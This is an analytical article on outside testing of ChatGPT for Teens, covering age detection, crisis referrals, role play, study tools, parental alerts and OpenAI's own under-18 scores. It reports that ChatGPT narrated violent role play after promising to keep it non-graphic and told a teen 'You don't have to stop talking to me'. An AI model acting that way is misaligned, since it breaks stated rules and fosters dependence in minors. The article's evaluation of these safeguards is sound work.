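Brendan Bouffard, a lawyer at Fairplay, also raised a concern about ChatGPT's long-term memory, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*. The feature is on by default in the teen version. A chatbot that remembers a teenager's troubles from last week is likely to seem more like a friend, even if it doesn't claim to have feelings.

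### A week of posing as 13-year-olds

Common Sense Media published its assessment on 7 October 2026. Most of its test accounts had a stated age under 18, so the age model wasn't needed to place them in ChatGPT for Teens. The group tested the model with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

For seven days, testers posed as young adolescents on these accounts. They sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed the start of puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, school clubs, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission or a lift. They also wrote that they were 13 and in middle school.

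None of the accounts moved to ChatGPT for Teens, even though some of ChatGPT's replies correctly stated the age the testers had given, 13. One answer, quoted by Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, began "At 13". Common Sense Media saw no extra safeguards or limits on features, and ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age.

Geoffrey Fowler works for the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests. He argued that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version, and that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving them access.

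OpenAI replied that the test was based on a misunderstanding of how the system works. It told Axios that the model deliberately relies on several signals instead of just accepting users' stated ages, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, users get some added content protections, but weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

### How much the age test proves

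If a prediction can take two weeks, the test ended halfway through that period. Some or all of the accounts might have moved in the second week, so the result cannot show that the model never recognizes such users. Repeating the test for three weeks would answer this objection. But Common Sense Media could hardly have known how long to wait, because OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the two weeks.

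The test gives some evidence about the first week. Suppose the group's "several" accounts were five, and that the model had the same independent chance of moving each one. The reported miss rate of 12% implies that the model identifies 88% of minors. If it did so within a week, the chance that all five accounts would stay where they were would be 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000. Even if the model moved only 45% of such accounts in a week, all five would stay put just 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than these figures imply, because testers from one organization, following similar plans, are not equivalent to five independent teenagers. But it is very unlikely that the model usually catches accounts like these in their first seven days.

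How closely the test accounts resemble real teenagers' accounts is harder to judge. The group doesn't say how long the accounts had existed, but it added accounts for the tests after the launch, so these were probably new and gave the model little history. At least one was a paid account. All were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the people using them were posing as teenagers. A model that gives a lot of weight to habits might have detected behavior unusual for a teenager, such as activity in the middle of a school day.

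The testers made the task easier in one respect, though, by packing a week with clues that many real teenagers never give. A 15-year-old who asks about chemistry and football may go months without mentioning puberty or a locker. If the model could not act on such obvious evidence within a week, it will probably take longer to identify a teenager who says less, or never identify them.

ChatGPT could say its user was 13 while treating the account as an adult's, probably because two different systems were at work. The language model that writes the replies receives the whole conversation. The age-prediction model determines the settings, and OpenAI says this model uses the "general topics" of chats. If it receives only labels such as "health" or "homework", the sentence in which a user gives their age may never reach it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the system works this way.

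OpenAI's answer that it doesn't simply accept a stated age makes more sense for users who claim to be adults than for those who say they are children, since few adults gain anything by repeatedly telling a chatbot that they are 13. OpenAI still has good reason not to move an account because of one sentence, since novelists write in the voice of a 13-year-old, parents paste in their children's questions, and people joke.

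OpenAI already accepts this reasoning at sign-up. Someone who enters a birth date that makes them 13 goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, without a two-week wait for other signals. If the same person claims to be 19 and later admits in a chat to being 13, they can apparently stay in the adult version for at least a week. OpenAI could ask such users to confirm their age, or apply the teen settings until it has made a prediction. An adult who was only writing a story would lose very little. Anthropic acts on the same evidence differently, with a rule that staff review accounts whose users say they are too young.

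OpenAI's reply mentions temporary protections, which implies that new accounts get something between teen and adult settings. This suggests that its default for doubtful cases doesn't put every new adult account under full teen settings. The help page doesn't describe these protections. They may also explain why the testers saw no change midweek, if they had been in place since the first day.

Common Sense Media worried that if ChatGPT talks to a child as if they were 13, a parent could easily assume that the teen protections are on. The account settings are a better guide because they show whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18.

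The group wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work, and to treat anyone who has not verified their age as under 18. Together, these measures would close the gap the group's testers found, but they would also lock adults out until they supplied a selfie or an ID, the burden that age prediction was meant to avoid. A less drastic step would be to give unverified users the teen version.

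ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) points out that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it reviews. Common Sense Media also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. Even so, Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that the August launch looked like "much more of a marketing announcement" than a finished piece of engineering.

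### What a recognized teenager gets

Identifying a user as a teenager is useful only if the teen version protects them. Common Sense Media was well placed to measure that protection because it had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August. It ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September, after checking that the accounts had the new version. It used more than 4,000 prompts across both periods.

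The mental-health part of the test had 390 different prompts. Before the testers began, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The testers ran these on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained:

| Content of the reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
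| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals comes from the fourth row. ChatGPT missed 26% after the launch and 23% before, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The fall in hotline mentions, equal to about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance.

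The averages also hide large differences between topics. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered unneeded crisis resources in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Teenagers who often see unnecessary referrals may learn to ignore the ones they need.

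Although the advice became worse in some ways, ChatGPT's more frequent suggestions to involve a trusted adult could be valuable, because a teenager may be more likely to talk to an aunt than to call a hotline. The group's clinical reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT wrote after the launch to be sound, and some of it better than before. Its replies were about half as long but harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on the same prompts, which is a poor fit for a 13-year-old.

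After the launch, ChatGPT also asked questions in only 13% of its replies to the crisis prompts, down from virtually all of them before. The earlier questions were often meant to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger.

These changes cannot all be attributed to ChatGPT for Teens, because OpenAI also changed its models. Common Sense Media acknowledged that any change to the underlying model between the two testing periods would affect the comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company replaced ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on 6 August, during the first period. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second.

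OpenAI's own tests suggest that the August model change could have affected the results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that followed its policies fell from 96.7% with the last version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the replacements. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. The new model also wrote shorter answers on a general health test. Some of the apparent effects of the teen version may therefore have appeared on adult accounts too. Common Sense Media could have checked this by running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods.

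OpenAI disputed the hotline result, telling Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period studied. Both findings could be true if OpenAI counted the total number of times users saw a hotline. That total would rise as more accounts entered ChatGPT for Teens, even if each reply became less likely to include a hotline. The share of crisis conversations that led to a hotline would be a fairer comparison.

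### Role play, friendship and homework

ChatGPT refused every prompt for sexual or romantic role play both before and after the launch, so this was not an improvement. But when a tester spoke to it as a jealous partner without mentioning sex or romance, ChatGPT took on the role and answered.

ChatGPT followed the rule against violent role play less reliably. In one case it said it would keep a scene non-graphic and then narrated it in the first person. OpenAI's new rules for under-18s forbid such role play even when it is non-graphic.

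The launch appears to have made little difference to how human ChatGPT sounds. The group ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were functionally identical to those from before August. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour when asked. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same words it had used before the launch.

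Testers found no meaningful difference between what a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old received. The American Psychological Association had asked OpenAI in 2025 to be more protective of younger users. The company wouldn't need a better age model to do this for teenagers who give their real birth date, because it already knows their age.

The study tools were easy to avoid. With Study mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch. During Study Hours, a teenager could leave Study mode by deleting a short tag from the message. Fried reports that OpenAI chose to allow this flexibility after consulting teenagers and education experts. Quiet Hours were stricter, but a teenager could get around them by changing the time zone on their device.

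OpenAI's approach has some merit, though it will disappoint parents who expected a strict block. A teen version that refused to finish any homework would give teenagers a strong reason to claim to be adults, and they would then also lose the limits on sexual and violent content. If OpenAI makes the study rules stricter, as Common Sense Media recommends, it will need an age model that is harder to fool.

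### Missing alerts and the three-hour delay

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in chats that lasted from a few minutes to an hour. They were explicit about the danger from early on, but none of the parents received an alert.

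OpenAI objected that the accounts were not ready. While reviewing the draft, it told the group that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later added this to a help article. It told the Associated Press that the "bulk" of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler wrote that alerts also failed well after the three hours had passed.

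The accounts linked for less than three hours show a delay in setting up the controls, not a failure to recognize a crisis. The delay still matters, because a worried parent might link the accounts on the evening a child seems most at risk, and OpenAI's instructions at the time didn't warn parents to wait. The accounts linked for longer are better evidence of missed crises, but the group doesn't say how many there were. If there were ten, OpenAI's objection would explain little of the result, but if there were only two, the result would be close to anecdotal.

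The group's wider testing did produce four alerts, all on accounts that had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of the testing on those subjects, a clear improvement that meets OpenAI's target. But none of the parents learnt when the conversation had taken place, and ChatGPT sent no further alert when the later post-launch chats returned to the same dangers.

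Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious any one message is. The results fit that conclusion, but the older accounts had presumably also been linked for much longer, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of chat history from the effect of time since linking. A tester could separate them by linking a new account, waiting a day and then starting the same conversation.

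### OpenAI's own under-18 scores

OpenAI began publishing test results for teenagers on 6 August, in the safety report for its updated GPT-5.6 models. It took difficult examples based on real use, including attempts to get around the rules, and scored how well each model followed its standards for under-18s. A score of 1 would be perfect:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
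|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. This is surprising for eating disorders, where the score rose by 17 points out of 100. If the examples were independent, a rise that large would normally be significant with more than about 50 examples per model, so the test may have been quite small.

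GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The largest gains were again on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI added the rules for teenagers during the later stage of Astra's training so that the model would apply them more consistently when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It tested Astra with those protections switched on. OpenAI warns that the scores come from unusually hard cases and do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

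OpenAI's high self-harm scores are compatible with Common Sense Media's hotline figures. OpenAI mainly measured whether a reply broke its rules, while the outside testers also recorded whether it directed the teenager to help. ChatGPT can refuse a dangerous request without mentioning a hotline. Consistent with OpenAI's scores, the outside testers found that ChatGPT generally didn't give teenagers instructions for harming themselves.

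The two sets of results differ more on emotional reliance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 in OpenAI's test, whereas Common Sense Media called the risk of dependence "pervasive". OpenAI's examples may have been mostly extreme cases, such as a teenager who wants ChatGPT to replace all their friends, while the outside testers also objected to milder remarks about favourite colours and being glad to chat. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's test conversations to tell how much of the gap comes from the examples and how much from the standard used to judge them. Common Sense Media has asked the company to share data of this kind.
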